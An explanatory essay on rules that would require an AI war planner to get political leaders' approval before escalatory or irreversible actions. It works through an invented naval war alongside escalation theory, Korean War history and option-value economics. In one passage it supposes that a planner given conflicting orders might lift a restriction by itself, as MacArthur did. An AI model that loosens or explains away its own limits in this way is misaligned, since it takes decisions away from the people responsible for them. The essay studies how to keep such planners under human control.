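# When an AI War Planner Must Ask Political Leaders First: Consultation Triggers for Irreversible and Escalatory Actions

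## What it means to make an AI war planner ask first

A consultation trigger is a rule that bars an AI planner from carrying out a specified class of action until political leaders have decided on it. An AI planner is a system that proposes, sequences or directs military operations to achieve aims those leaders have set. "Political leaders" here means the elected or appointed civilians at the top of a government, or deputies they have named for this purpose.

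Human commanders have long worked under rules of this kind. A general may be free to move divisions within a theatre of war but need the president's approval to send them across a neighbouring country's border. Governments reserve such decisions because some military actions have political effects far larger than their military ones. A single strike can bring a new country into a war or push a nuclear-armed opponent closer to using its arsenal. An AI planner makes this problem harder because it can produce decisions faster than any human staff and may not detect that a proposal raises a political question, as an experienced officer might, unless its designers have given it a rule or trained it to recognise such cases.

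### An invented war

The war in this example and its numbers are invented. State A is fighting State B, which has nuclear weapons, over an island. A's ally, State C, hosts the bases that A's aircraft and ships operate from. A's leaders have handed the naval campaign to an AI planner with four aims: keep B's troops off the island, keep losses low, keep C in the alliance, and avoid giving B cause to use a nuclear weapon. The planner proposes 400 actions a day, about one every three and a half minutes.

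Most of the planner's recommendations are routine, such as moving a tanker aircraft further north or swapping the positions of two frigates. Then it proposes a strike on a radar station on B's mainland coast, because the radar guides missiles toward A's ships. The naval case is good, but A has not yet hit B's home territory in this war, and the radar may belong to the network that would warn B of a nuclear attack. The bombers would also take off from C, whose parliament votes next week on whether to keep the bases open. A planner with an excellent model of naval combat could rate this strike the best action of the day, and A's head of government would still want to see it first.

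A worry similar to the one about C has come up in real politics. In June 2026, US Senator Ruben Gallego's office (2026) published six questions he had put to the defence secretary about autonomous weapons. In one, he asked whether the Pentagon had assessed efforts by adversaries to cause or exploit incidents with such weapons in order to undermine American basing and overflight rights.

### The four parts of a trigger

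A's leaders might deal with the radar station by writing this rule:

> Before any strike on B's mainland, the planner must obtain a decision from the head of government or the defence minister. If neither answers within 45 minutes of the request, the planner cancels the strike and continues with the rest of the campaign.

The rule has a condition, an authority, a time limit and a default if no one replies. The condition is the fact that activates the rule. Software can check whether a target is on "B's mainland" by comparing its coordinates with a map. A rule is a bright-line trigger when its condition is fixed in advance like this and leaves the planner little to judge. If the leaders had written "any dangerously escalatory strike" instead, the planner would have had to use its learned judgment to estimate what they consider dangerous.

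The authority is whoever is allowed to answer the planner's request. If the rule names nobody, the request will probably end up with the duty officer, who has no mandate to decide war policy. The time limit sets how long the leaders have to think and how long the planner must keep bombers and escorts ready for a strike that may never happen. The default is what the planner does if no answer arrives. The leaders may be asleep, travelling or unable to agree, and B has every reason to jam the link.

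Real bureaucracies write rules with these same parts. In October 2026 the Pentagon, which the present administration calls the Department of War, issued a memorandum to speed up the approval of defences against drones. According to its press release, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, every approval barrier must have a designated owner, a timeline and a path for escalation. If an approval authority has not acted within 30 days, the requester notifies the office of the Secretary of War. A missed deadline therefore moves the request up a level without approving or rejecting it. The memorandum covers the fielding of equipment and does not change the rules for operational use, and 30 days is no guide to the right deadline in a naval campaign, but the same structure applies to consultation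 rules for an AI war planner.

A rule can involve leaders in an action without making it wait for them. For the radar strike there are four possible arrangements:

| Arrangement | When the leader hears of the strike | What happens if the leader is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | Before | The strike does not go ahead |
| Veto | Before | The strike goes ahead when the time runs out |
| Notice | Before or during | The strike goes ahead; the planner was not waiting for an answer |
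| Review | Afterwards | The strike has already happened |

Authorization and veto look identical when the leader answers the request. They differ only when nobody answers, because an action that needs authorization then stops, while one subject to a veto goes ahead. The default therefore deserves as much care as the condition. A rule that lets a strike proceed after 45 minutes of silence is a veto, even if it is titled "authorization". Nuclear forces have the strictest version of authorization, positive control, under which they go no further without an affirmative and authenticated order.

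Notice and review are still useful, although neither can undo an action such as the destruction of a radar station. A head of government may want to hear about a collision at sea before the press does, without wanting to decide anything. A weekly review of the planner's log can show that the list of conditions is missing one.

### Why leaders can neither write everything down nor approve everything

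Even good instructions would not remove the planner's need to ask. A's leaders gave it four aims, but the aims conflict, and nobody has said how much of one to give up for another. The head of government has probably never asked herself how many ships she would lose to keep C in the alliance. Any figure entered in the planner's settings in peacetime would be a guess, and the planner would apply it as policy. She also knows things that the planner does not. B's foreign minister may have sent word through a neutral embassy that he is willing to talk on Thursday, and she may have told only three people. Some aims she will not write down, such as the point at which she would give up the island, because that information would be very valuable to B.

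Leaders also change their minds when the case they planned for arrives. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy and his advisers decided that if a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane, the United States would attack the missile site responsible. Four days later a missile did shoot down a U-2 over Cuba, killing its pilot, and Kennedy held back the attack. An AI planner instructed to follow the earlier decision would have attacked. One case is little evidence of how often this happens, but consultation triggers exist for cases like this one, in which the stakes were nuclear and the leader who had approved a clear instruction no longer wanted it carried out.

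If the planner sent A's leaders every request, they couldn't keep up. At five minutes to read and decide each one (another invented number), 400 requests would take more than 33 hours. Even if several deputies shared the work, the planner would lose much of its speed waiting for answers. The leaders would have nothing useful to add about the tanker aircraft, and after a few hours of reading such requests they would be less likely to notice the radar station. If only eight of the 400 requests reached them, they would need 40 minutes.

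So most of the difficulty is in choosing the eight conditions. A poor choice can lead to misses, where the planner carries out an action without asking that leaders would have wanted to decide on, or false alarms, where it sends leaders a request they did not need to see. Longer lists tend to reduce misses but produce more false alarms. A false alarm wastes five minutes and some readiness, while a miss may start a wider war. How many false alarms to tolerate depends on how much the leaders' answers are likely to improve the outcome, which decision theorists call the value of information.

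### How far this is from present practice

No public document describes an AI system that holds strategic command of a war, so anyone designing consultation triggers for one has to reason largely from how governments have controlled human commanders. The comparison is imperfect because a human admiral reads the newspapers, has met the minister, and knows the consequences of embarrassing the government.

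Militaries' current use of AI is much more modest. In November 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told a conference that developing targets relies less on AI than on intelligence reports, satellite imagery and other work led by people. "We're not that sophisticated in doing these kinds of things," he said, according to *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*, a Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times. But according to the same story, planning for an American strike in Iran in February involved an AI targeting system. The strike hit a girls' school and killed more than 100 people, and the United States has not released the findings of its investigation.

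The Pentagon's own doctrine points toward a larger role for AI. In April 2026 it approved, without announcing it, a revision of its joint targeting procedures, which American forces use to decide what to fire at. Bloomberg reviewed the unreleased document and described it in June, in a story that NDTV carried. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates each action, and looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". For the strikes it covers, that would be a shift from authorization toward veto or notice. The document adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. It also cautions against over-reliance on AI without human oversight and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

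A Pentagon official replied to Bloomberg that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Both accounts can be true, since the official described the present and the chapter concerns the future. But the official did not define which decisions are critical, or whether the human must be the president or could be a lieutenant, and a trigger has to settle both.

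The governing American policy is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). President Trump signed it on 5 June 2026, replacing a Biden-era memorandum. It gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, and required a review every year after that. The stated purpose is to deliberately adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum defines the chain of command as the designated succession of individuals through whom authority, direction and control run. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed.

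A planner could meet that definition of controllability with a good display and an off switch, which would let people watch and correct it but wouldn't require it to wait before acting. Respect for the chain of command comes closer to a consultation trigger, because a planner that struck B's mainland without asking would be making a decision that belonged to someone higher up. The public text doesn't list such decisions, but a classified annex due within the same 90 days may.

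In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz assessed the memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, found more continuity with the Biden policy than change, and welcomed the emphasis on a human chain of command that runs from the American people through the president to the soldier. But that emphasis concerns accountability, which doesn't require asking first. A commander can be fully accountable for a strike that the president would have forbidden. Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, pointed out that the memorandum denies companies any power to disable a system on which the forces depend, but leaves unresolved whether the AI developer, the executive, the courts or Congress should set the limits on the system's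 lawful use.

Directive 3000.09 is a poor fit for consultation triggers. Its first version, which FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, summarised in 2012, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that picks and attacks targets by itself after a person has switched it on. On a plain reading, that definition excludes a planner that writes orders for human crews, since the crews carry out the attacks. The Pentagon made its first major revision to the directive in January 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The directive also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard that has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). That standard concerns the judgment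 of commanders and operators, and which decisions they should refer to civilian leaders is a separate question.

The 90 days ran out on 3 September 2026. By early December, no announcement of an updated directive had come to light. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published on 2 December, covered the Pentagon's plans for a new command for drones and robotic forces but did not mention an updated directive. This is weak evidence that the update does not exist, because the April targeting doctrine also stayed out of the news for about two months.

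Nuclear weapons are the only area where governments and legislators have come close to drawing a line as definite as a consultation trigger needs. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft defence bill that would keep AI out of any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The draft does not ban AI from nuclear targeting, as the Arms Control Association points out, although a separate Senate bill would. In mid-November Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final text of the defence bill, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

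The clearest line that major powers have stated together dates from November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed, according to the White House's account, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement is a single sentence in a summit readout, and it does not define human control or provide a way to check compliance. In the invented war, it would forbid either side to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch, but it would not cover A's strike on the radar station, which might lead B's leaders to start considering a launch.

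## Choosing the actions to list: what escalation theory offers

A's leaders need conditions that cover actions far less serious than a nuclear launch, but they have time for only about eight requests a day. Cold War strategists spent decades trying to locate the points at which a limited war becomes a different and worse one, so their work offers many candidates. Each of these points is an escalation threshold, meaning that at least one party would regard crossing it as a significant change in the war's intensity or scope.

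### Kahn's ladder

Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, drew up the most famous catalogue of thresholds in *On Escalation* (1965). He pictured a confrontation between two nuclear powers as a ladder with 44 rungs. A review in The Harvard Crimson (1965) followed the climb from an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, through six thresholds to "spasm war", in which a country fires its whole arsenal. The thresholds sort the rungs into seven groups, which the Baloogan Campaign wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder* reproduces from Kahn's text:

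| Rungs | Group | Threshold crossed on the way in |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Subcrisis maneuvering | None |
| 4–9 | Traditional crises | Don't rock the boat |
| 10–20 | Intense crises | Nuclear war is unthinkable |
| 21–25 | Bizarre crises | No nuclear use |
| 26–31 | Exemplary central attacks | Central sanctuary |
| 32–38 | Military central wars | Central war |
| 39–44 | Civilian central wars | City targeting |

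By "central" Kahn meant the homelands of the two superpowers, which remained a sanctuary for as long as neither attacked the other's.

The thresholds are more useful than the rungs to someone writing triggers. According to the British magazine Prospect, rungs four to nine run from a "Confrontation of Wills" to "Dramatic Military Confrontations". Officials could disagree at length about which of these rungs they were on. They would find it much easier to agree on whether anyone had used a nuclear weapon or bombed a homeland.

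For A's war, though, the ladder has too few rungs in the range where the planner works. RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), by Forrest Morgan, Karl Mueller and colleagues, points out that more than half of the rungs involve some use of nuclear weapons and only a few are purely conventional. The whole campaign for the island, including all 400 of the planner's daily proposals, would fall on rung 12, "large conventional war". Kahn also put the central sanctuary threshold above the first use of nuclear weapons, whereas A is considering conventional strikes on B's mainland. According to the Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022), he offered the ladder as an aid to understanding and warned against treating it as a rigid template for every crisis. A's leaders can use his thresholds without keeping them in his order.

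### Limits that both sides can see

Thomas Schelling, an American economist, asked why any limit holds in a war when the two sides are trying to kill each other and rarely sign anything. He treated limited war as a kind of bargaining in which each side has to guess where the other will stop. Military Strategy Magazine's *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines* calls much of this bargaining "tacit agreements", including agreements about how to conduct the war itself. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) argued that the two sides' guesses can meet only at limits that are conspicuous to both and differ in kind from the alternatives. In one of his examples, poison gas, two enemies can arrive at a rule of "no gas" without talking, but "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom, and each side will suspect the other of stretching it.

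Both sides in the Korean War kept to limits of this kind. The United States did not bomb across the Yalu, the river between North Korea and China, and did not use nuclear weapons. Its enemies did not attack American bases in Japan or bomb the vital port area of Pusan, and they attacked ships only with shore batteries, according to a passage quoted in the Isegoria blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*.

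The amount of damage is a poor guide to where such lines fall. RAND notes that the firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 caused far more death and destruction than the atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima that August, yet leaders in both countries took Hiroshima as the start of a new phase of the war. A trigger based on expected casualties would have wrongly ranked Tokyo as the greater escalation.

Schelling's argument gives A's leaders a practical reason to prefer conditions such as "B's mainland" to conditions such as "heavy bombing". B's generals can see where the coastline is, so they will notice if A stays on its side for a month and when the first bomb lands beyond it.

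### What counts as escalation

The US Air Force commissioned RAND's study after a run of war games that escalated, including one in 2004 that surprised both its players and its organizers. The study defines escalation as a rise in a conflict's intensity or scope that "crosses threshold(s) considered significant by one or more of the participants". By this definition, A can double the number of sorties over the island without escalating if neither side considers the increase significant. But if B alone regards an action as a new stage of the war, A has escalated, even if A's leaders did not see it that way.

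Escalation is vertical when a side fights more intensely, for instance with new weapons or against new kinds of target. It is horizontal when the fighting spreads to new places. The study adds a political dimension for changes such as more extreme war aims or looser rules for protecting civilians. It also warns against relying on these labels, since a blockade of an enemy's homeland during a regional war could be all three at once. The labels are still useful for checking a draft list for gaps. A list that covers only weapons and targets, for example, is probably missing entries on the spread of fighting to new places.

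The study's other distinction, between deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation, matters more for an AI planner. In deliberate escalation, a side knows it is crossing a threshold and expects to gain by it, as Germany did when it began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War. When a planner recommends such a step, the escalation is part of the plan, so a rule can require the planner to ask political leaders first.

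In inadvertent escalation, a side deliberately takes an action but doesn't realise that the enemy will see it as escalation. A rule that said "ask before escalating" would never trigger consultation in such a case, because the planner would classify the action as routine. A bright-line condition, such as one based on where the bomb will land or what the target is connected to, would trigger consultation whatever the planner thought of the consequences.

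Accidental escalation starts with something nobody ordered. On 24 August 1940, a few German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, which contributed to the German decision to bomb British cities. Better navigation might have prevented the first attack, but a consultation trigger could not have, because nobody had proposed the attack.

### Three candidate triggers

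**Crossing a nuclear or strategic threshold.** Under the narrowest version, the planner must ask before any use of a nuclear weapon. If A has nuclear weapons but gives the planner no control over them, this rule would never apply, and it would not cover anything the planner might do that leads B to use its own.

A wider version covers any attack on B's nuclear forces, or on the sensors, command posts and communications that those forces depend on. It covers the radar station if A's intelligence officers have recorded that the station may belong to the warning network. If the station is listed in their database only as a coastal radar, the planner goes ahead without asking A's leaders. The rule also misses actions that threaten B's government without touching a nuclear system, such as a strike that kills the prime minister. As long as B keeps its nuclear and conventional systems apart, the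 rule should send A's leaders few actions that they would not want to see.

**Striking a new category of target.** The planner must ask before it attacks a kind of target that A has not yet attacked in this war. This rule follows Schelling closely, since a first attack on power stations differs in kind from a tenth attack on warships. Its main advantage over a list of named targets is that it would cover targets A's leaders never thought to list.

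Its weakness is that someone has to define the categories. If A bombed a small radar on the island last week, a planner with a single category called "radars" would treat the mainland station as the same kind of target and not ask about it. Finer categories would prompt a request, but they would also produce a great many requests in the first days of the war, when every category is new. Leaders who approve one strike may also unintentionally approve the whole category. A's head of government could reasonably approve this radar and refuse the next, so she would have to state how far her approval extends.

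A rule about targets also does not cover the choice of weapon. During NATO's 1995 air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, alliance planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for an air-defence target in western Bosnia purely because they suited the job. RAND recounts that Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw this first use of cruise missiles as a major escalation. In the same conflict, Italy refused to host American F-117 stealth fighters because it considered them too escalatory. This dismayed American officers, who saw little political difference between a 2,000-pound bomb dropped from an F-117 and the same bomb dropped from an F-16. An AI planner that optimised for military effect would probably make the same mistake as NATO's planners, so the list should include "first use of a type of weapon" as a separate item.

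**Entering a new theater.** This rule requires a decision before forces or weapons enter territory, waters or airspace where A has not yet fought. It covers the radar strike because the target is on B's mainland, and it would also cover a frigate chasing a submarine into a neutral country's waters. Software can check for this using a map, and the rule would produce few requests because new theaters are rare.

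The rule works less well for State C. A's aircraft have flown from C's bases since the war began, so a take-off from C isn't new, but one to bomb B's homeland might make C a target for the first time. To catch that, the rule must count where an attack starts as well as where it lands. Maps also don't help much with satellites and computer networks. HCSS, a Dutch think tank, describes horizontal escalation as a sidestep off the ladder into another place, time or domain, so the planner would need a list of domains as well as its list of places.

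A trigger set at a border can also come too late in a plan. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg, wanted to keep Britain out of the war. His army's mobilisation plan sent troops into Belgium to seize the transport hub at Liège, and this would activate Britain's commitment to defend Belgium. According to RAND, only the German army could have told him that mobilising against France meant marching into Belgium. A trigger at the Belgian border would have fired after the army had already begun a plan with no other route. An AI planner should therefore check the later steps of an operation against the list before it starts the first one.

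### Korea in the autumn of 1950

General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces in Korea, worked under written limits of roughly these kinds. North Korea had invaded the South in June 1950, and by late September MacArthur was preparing to cross the 38th parallel, the line that had divided the two states. The US government wanted to destroy what remained of the North Korean army without drawing China or the Soviet Union, which both bordered North Korea, into the war.

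On 27 September the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, told MacArthur that "as a matter of policy" no non-Korean ground forces would operate in the province next to the Soviet Union or along the border with Manchuria, in north-eastern China. Three days later the secretary of defense sent a friendlier message, saying he wanted MacArthur to feel "unhampered tactically and strategically" in going north of the 38th parallel. Both texts appear in *Signs of Victory*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, on Korean War Online.

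On 17 October, MacArthur drew a line that came within 40 miles of the Manchurian border and reserved the ground beyond it for South Korean troops. On 24 October, he dropped the restriction and ordered his commanders to drive forward with all their forces. The Joint Chiefs found out and asked for his reasons, adding that the order was "a matter of some concern here".

His reply can be read as a list of ways around a badly built trigger. He wrote that South Korean troops were too few and too poorly led to take and hold the border areas. He argued that the September directive allowed for changes as events required, that it called the restriction a matter of policy, which he distinguished from a ban, and that the "unhampered" message had modified it anyway. He also claimed to have covered the whole subject with President Truman at their Wake Island conference on 15 October, although no one else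 there recorded any mention of it. The Joint Chiefs let his order stand. General Collins, a member of the Joint Chiefs, later cited it as a violation of orders.

The directive's condition was clear enough, since anyone could tell an American division from a South Korean one and find the border provinces on a map. But the directive gave MacArthur no procedure for asking permission, and it did not settle whether a general message of encouragement could cancel a specific limit. In practice the Joint Chiefs could only notice what he had done, and they noticed late. An AI planner that received the same two messages might well resolve the conflict as MacArthur did, because the later one came from a higher official and favoured the mission. A's leaders could prevent this by requiring any order that lifts a trigger to name it.

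The dispute over the Yalu bridges followed within two weeks. Chinese troops were crossing the bridges into Korea, and MacArthur ordered his bombers to destroy the bridges. *US Policy on Korean War (2)*, a newspaper column by Kim (2010), reports that three hours before take-off the Joint Chiefs postponed all bombing within five miles of the Manchurian border. They told MacArthur that his order violated Washington's directive and endangered a major political manoeuvre in the United Nations.

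MacArthur protested, and on 6 November the Joint Chiefs gave way in part. In a telegram published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, they accepted that destroying the bridges would help to protect his forces, unless China and even the Soviet Union stepped up their efforts in response to "what they might well construe as an attack on Manchuria". They authorised him to bomb the Korean end of the bridges if he still thought this necessary when the message arrived. They also remarked that the situation he now described had changed considerably since his previous report. The pause had given Washington new information and led to a narrower operation than the one MacArthur proposed. An AI planner would have to be able to accept a limited approval like this one, as well as a yes or a no.

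American practice became more orderly after Truman dismissed MacArthur in April 1951. The Joint Chiefs had earlier barred bombers from attacking the port of Rashin, near the Soviet border. In July 1951 the Far East command asked them to lift the restriction, arguing that it could attack the port without violating the border. The Joint Chiefs asked the secretary of defense to obtain the president's approval, according to a telegram and its notes at the Office of the Historian. That month they also sent MacArthur's successor, General Matthew Ridgway, a directive that combined his earlier orders into one text and rescinded those that conflicted with it.

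### When the threshold belongs to the enemy

Korea also illustrates the main objection to any list of this kind, which is that it may protect the wrong threshold. The September directive protected the Manchurian border. RAND notes that more recent research in Chinese records suggests Beijing's threshold was the 38th parallel, whereas historians had long assumed that the approach to the Yalu provoked China to intervene. American troops crossed the parallel in early October, and Chinese troops began to enter Korea in the middle of the month, according to another chapter of the Army's history. China was therefore already intervening when MacArthur broke the directive's limit on 24 October, and obeying it would not have prevented the intervention.

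A trigger at the 38th parallel would not have been enough either, because leaders who are consulted may still misjudge the enemy. Korean War Online's *The Invasion of North Korea* describes how American leaders knew that their forces were about to cross the parallel and delayed announcing any plan to occupy the North while they sought United Nations approval. Beijing had issued a public warning, but Washington considered the possibility of Chinese intervention and dismissed it. Even on 28 October, an American assessment held that "the auspicious time for intervention has long since passed".

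The enemy may also have good reasons to keep its thresholds secret. Barry Posen, an American political scientist, analysed the most dangerous case in the 1980s and in his book *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991). He imagined a conventional war in Europe in which NATO attacked Soviet air-defence radars and hunted Soviet missile submarines in the Arctic Ocean. NATO would have had ordinary military reasons for both, but to Soviet leaders the two operations together would have looked like the loss of early warning and of the forces that guaranteed retaliation. If they feared an American first strike, they might then have used nuclear weapons while they still could. They could hardly have warned NATO about this in advance, as RAND observes in its summary of Posen, because the warning would have revealed how vulnerable they were.

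*Escalation through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) applies the argument to present-day satellites, radars and communication links that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Its author, James Acton, co-directs the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. Non-nuclear weapons can increasingly reach these shared systems, even in space or far from the fighting. The paper describes three pressures that could result. The first is crisis instability, in which a country fears losing its nuclear weapons and is tempted to use them first. The second is "misinterpreted warning", in which a country mistakes a strike on a shared system for the start of a nuclear attack. The third is the "damage-limitation window". A country that hopes to limit the damage from a nuclear attack by destroying the enemy's missiles, before launch or in flight, needs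 its sensors to do so. As it loses them, it may conclude that it has to act now or not at all.

*For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) examines how an attack on a system that serves both conventional and nuclear forces also degrades the target's nuclear command and control. The radar station fits this argument almost exactly. If A bombs it, B loses radar coverage that an apology would not restore, and can't tell whether A attacked because of the ships or to prepare for a nuclear strike that will arrive in twenty minutes.

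It is uncertain how likely such escalation is. No country has ever used a nuclear weapon because of a conventional strike on its warning or command systems, so theorists have to reason about what frightened leaders would do. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones hit an early-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia, and no nuclear response followed. That is some evidence against the most alarming version of the theory, although the attack hit only one radar and came from a country without nuclear weapons. But three Russian experts, Alexey Arbatov, Vladimir Dvorkin and Petr Topychkanov, argue in Russia Matters' *Entanglement* that politicians and soldiers, including Russian ones, underestimate the danger because they assume that escalation would be deliberate. *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao 2018) calls a war between two nuclear-armed great powers unlikely but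 argues that new technology is making nuclear use in such a war more probable. Even a small probability would justify taking five minutes to ask A's head of government.

The best reply to the objection is to list actions by what the enemy might infer from them as well as by what A intends. A's staff would go through the kinds of operation the planner is likely to propose and ask, for each one, what B would be able to see and what the worst reasonable reading of it would be. For the invented war, some of the results might look like this:

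| Action | What A intends | What B might infer |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb the coastal radar | Protect A's ships from missiles | A is blinding B before a nuclear attack |
| Sink a submarine close to B's coast | Protect supply convoys | A is hunting the submarines that carry B's nuclear missiles |
| Jam a military satellite | Cut off the troops attacking the island | A is separating B's government from its nuclear forces |
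| Bomb a naval headquarters in B's capital | Disrupt the fleet | A is trying to kill B's leaders |
| Fly from C to bomb B's mainland | Save fuel and time | C has joined the war |

The right-hand column gives the reason for an entry, but the condition itself can be a plain fact. For example, the second row becomes "any attack on a submerged submarine within 100 miles of B's coast" (an invented figure). With that wording, the planner doesn't have to guess what B's admirals think, and the condition works even if nobody on A's side can tell one kind of submarine from another.

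RAND similarly recommends that human staffs make the enemy's thresholds an intelligence priority before a war and keep revising their estimates during it, so that leaders who cross a threshold do so knowingly. That won't find every threshold. According to the study, the other side often has not formed a view until the event occurs, and American leaders themselves may not know how they would respond to the destruction of their satellites. False alarms are also a problem, because B could draw an alarming inference from almost anything. If B's whole air-defence network feeds its nuclear warning system, every radar in the country belongs on the list. A's staff would have to confine the right-hand column to inferences that could plausibly bring another country into the war or lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, and ask the head of government for one decision about the network instead of forty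 about its parts.

### Wars that do not climb a ladder

Some critics doubt the picture of escalation behind all these thresholds. RAND's researchers object that a ladder runs in a single direction, but nobody can say whether shelling a city with ordinary explosives is a higher step than a gas attack on a military target. They also point out that "you cannot fall up a ladder". Climbing takes effort, but countries at war slide into escalation more easily than they get out of it. They prefer to imagine people edging down the side of a treacherous ravine. Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on nuclear policy, called the Cold War literature on escalation "deeply flawed" because it relied so heavily on rational choice, which might be scarce once someone had used a nuclear weapon.

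These criticisms would defeat a rule such as "ask before moving up a rung". They matter less for a list of separate conditions, because the planner doesn't need to know whether a strike on a satellite is worse than a strike on a port to ask about both. The doubt about leaders' rationality strengthens the case for asking early, because if leaders are likely to think badly after a certain point, it is more useful to ask them before it.

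But a list of actions can miss escalation that happens gradually rather than in steps. According to RAND, the American campaign against Japanese merchant shipping in the Second World War grew from near insignificance to the destruction of Japan's economy, and no single action changed the terms of the war. In Vietnam, the United States moved its bombing gradually closer to Hanoi. A's planner could also escalate gradually by sinking one or two of B's supply ships a day, in waters where it has fought since the first week, with a weapon it has used before, against a category of target that the head of government approved long ago. None of the three candidate triggers would fire. A's leaders would need a trigger based on the running total, such as the share of B's merchant fleet that the planner has sunk since they last discussed the campaign.

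## Deciding which actions count as irreversible

A's leaders also want a say before the planner does something they can't take back. This needs a separate test from escalation, which depends on whether either side sees an action as a new stage of the war. Irreversibility depends on whether A can regain the options it had before, soon enough to use them and without unacceptable losses.

A list of escalation thresholds can miss actions whose effects may be irreversible. Suppose the planner sends an aircraft carrier into a sea on B's far side, where A has not yet fought. The list would include this because B would probably see it as a new stage of the war, but the carrier can turn round the next morning. A day later the planner proposes routing a supply convoy around a submarine, whose position A knows only because it reads B's naval codes. The list would not include this because nobody would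 call a change of course escalation. But if B's admirals work out why the convoy turned, they will change their codes, and A may not break the new ones before the war ends.

### Physical, informational and political losses

Some irreversible losses are physical. A can't bring back dead sailors or put a destroyed satellite back together. In 2007 China blew up one of its own weather satellites in a weapons test, and thousands of pieces of debris stayed in orbit for years, endangering other countries' satellites. Jamming a satellite sometimes achieves the same military purpose as destroying it, and the interference ends when A switches off the transmitter.

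Informational losses concern what other people know. If A fires a missile that flies further than B thought possible, B will plan for that range from then on. In the Second World War, British commanders hid their codebreaking by sending a reconnaissance plane to "find" an enemy convoy before they attacked it, so that the enemy would blame the plane. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how AI agents can change course mid-task, distinguishes an agent's beliefs from its effects on the world. An agent can always discard its beliefs by cutting text from its working memory, but it can undo only some of its effects. It can't undo what B's admirals have learned.

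Political losses involve commitments. If A promised C's parliament that no aircraft would bomb B's homeland from C's bases, a single such flight breaks the promise. If B then bombs one of those bases, C is in the war, and A cannot reverse that by apologizing.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives a useful test for all of these, although it is about software agents that edit files and databases. According to the paper, an agent can restore an earlier state exactly only if someone recorded that state in full, the agent can bring it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. A can't restore a life, can't recover C's trust without C's consent, and can't undo the fact that B saw the missile.

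### What an irreversible choice gives up

Irreversibility matters more when A's leaders don't already know how each action will turn out. The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) explained why in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, using the decision whether to develop a piece of wild land. Building on the land today rules out restoring the wilderness if people later turn out to value it highly, while preserving it still allows building later. The French economist Claude Henry published the same argument independently that year. Both found that a decision-maker who ignores the chance to learn will undervalue keeping the choice open, even if she isn't averse to risk.

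The strike on the coastal radar has the same structure. In this invented version, the strike brings an immediate gain of 10 because A's ships are safer this week. Its later value depends on what the radar is for. If the radar only guides missiles, the strike brings a further gain of 20. If the radar also belongs to B's nuclear warning network, the strike brings a later loss of 40. A's intelligence officers think the two cases are equally likely and expect to know which is true within two days.

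| Choice | Immediate gain | If the radar only guides missiles | If it also warns of nuclear attack | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike now | 10 | 20 | −40 | 10 + ½ × 20 − ½ × 40 = 0 |
| Wait, then decide | 0 | 20 | 0, because A calls off the strike | ½ × 20 + ½ × 0 = 10 |
| Strike now, if A could undo it | 10 | 20 | 0, because A undoes the damage | 10 + ½ × 20 + ½ × 0 = 20 |

Waiting is better by 10, although it gives up a certain gain. But if A could undo the strike on hearing bad news, striking at once would be worth 20 and waiting would be a mistake. With the same odds and payoffs, whether A should wait depends only on whether A can reverse the strike.

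The possible gain of 20 adds equally to the value of striking now and of waiting, so its size gives an adviser no reason to urge A to strike now. The choice depends on whether the expected loss that A avoids by waiting (half of 40, or 20) is larger than the immediate gain it gives up (10).

Economists call the benefit of waiting to learn quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. If A waited two days and learned nothing, it would still face an average loss of 10 from striking, so it would not strike and would end with 0. Learning raises that to 10, so the quasi-option value is 10. Hanemann (1989) showed in *Information and the concept of option value* that this figure is distinct from the value of information in the decision as a whole. Suppose the immediate gain were 15. Striking now would then be worth 5. Learning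 would still add 10 to the value of waiting, but the chance to learn would leave A only 5 better off.

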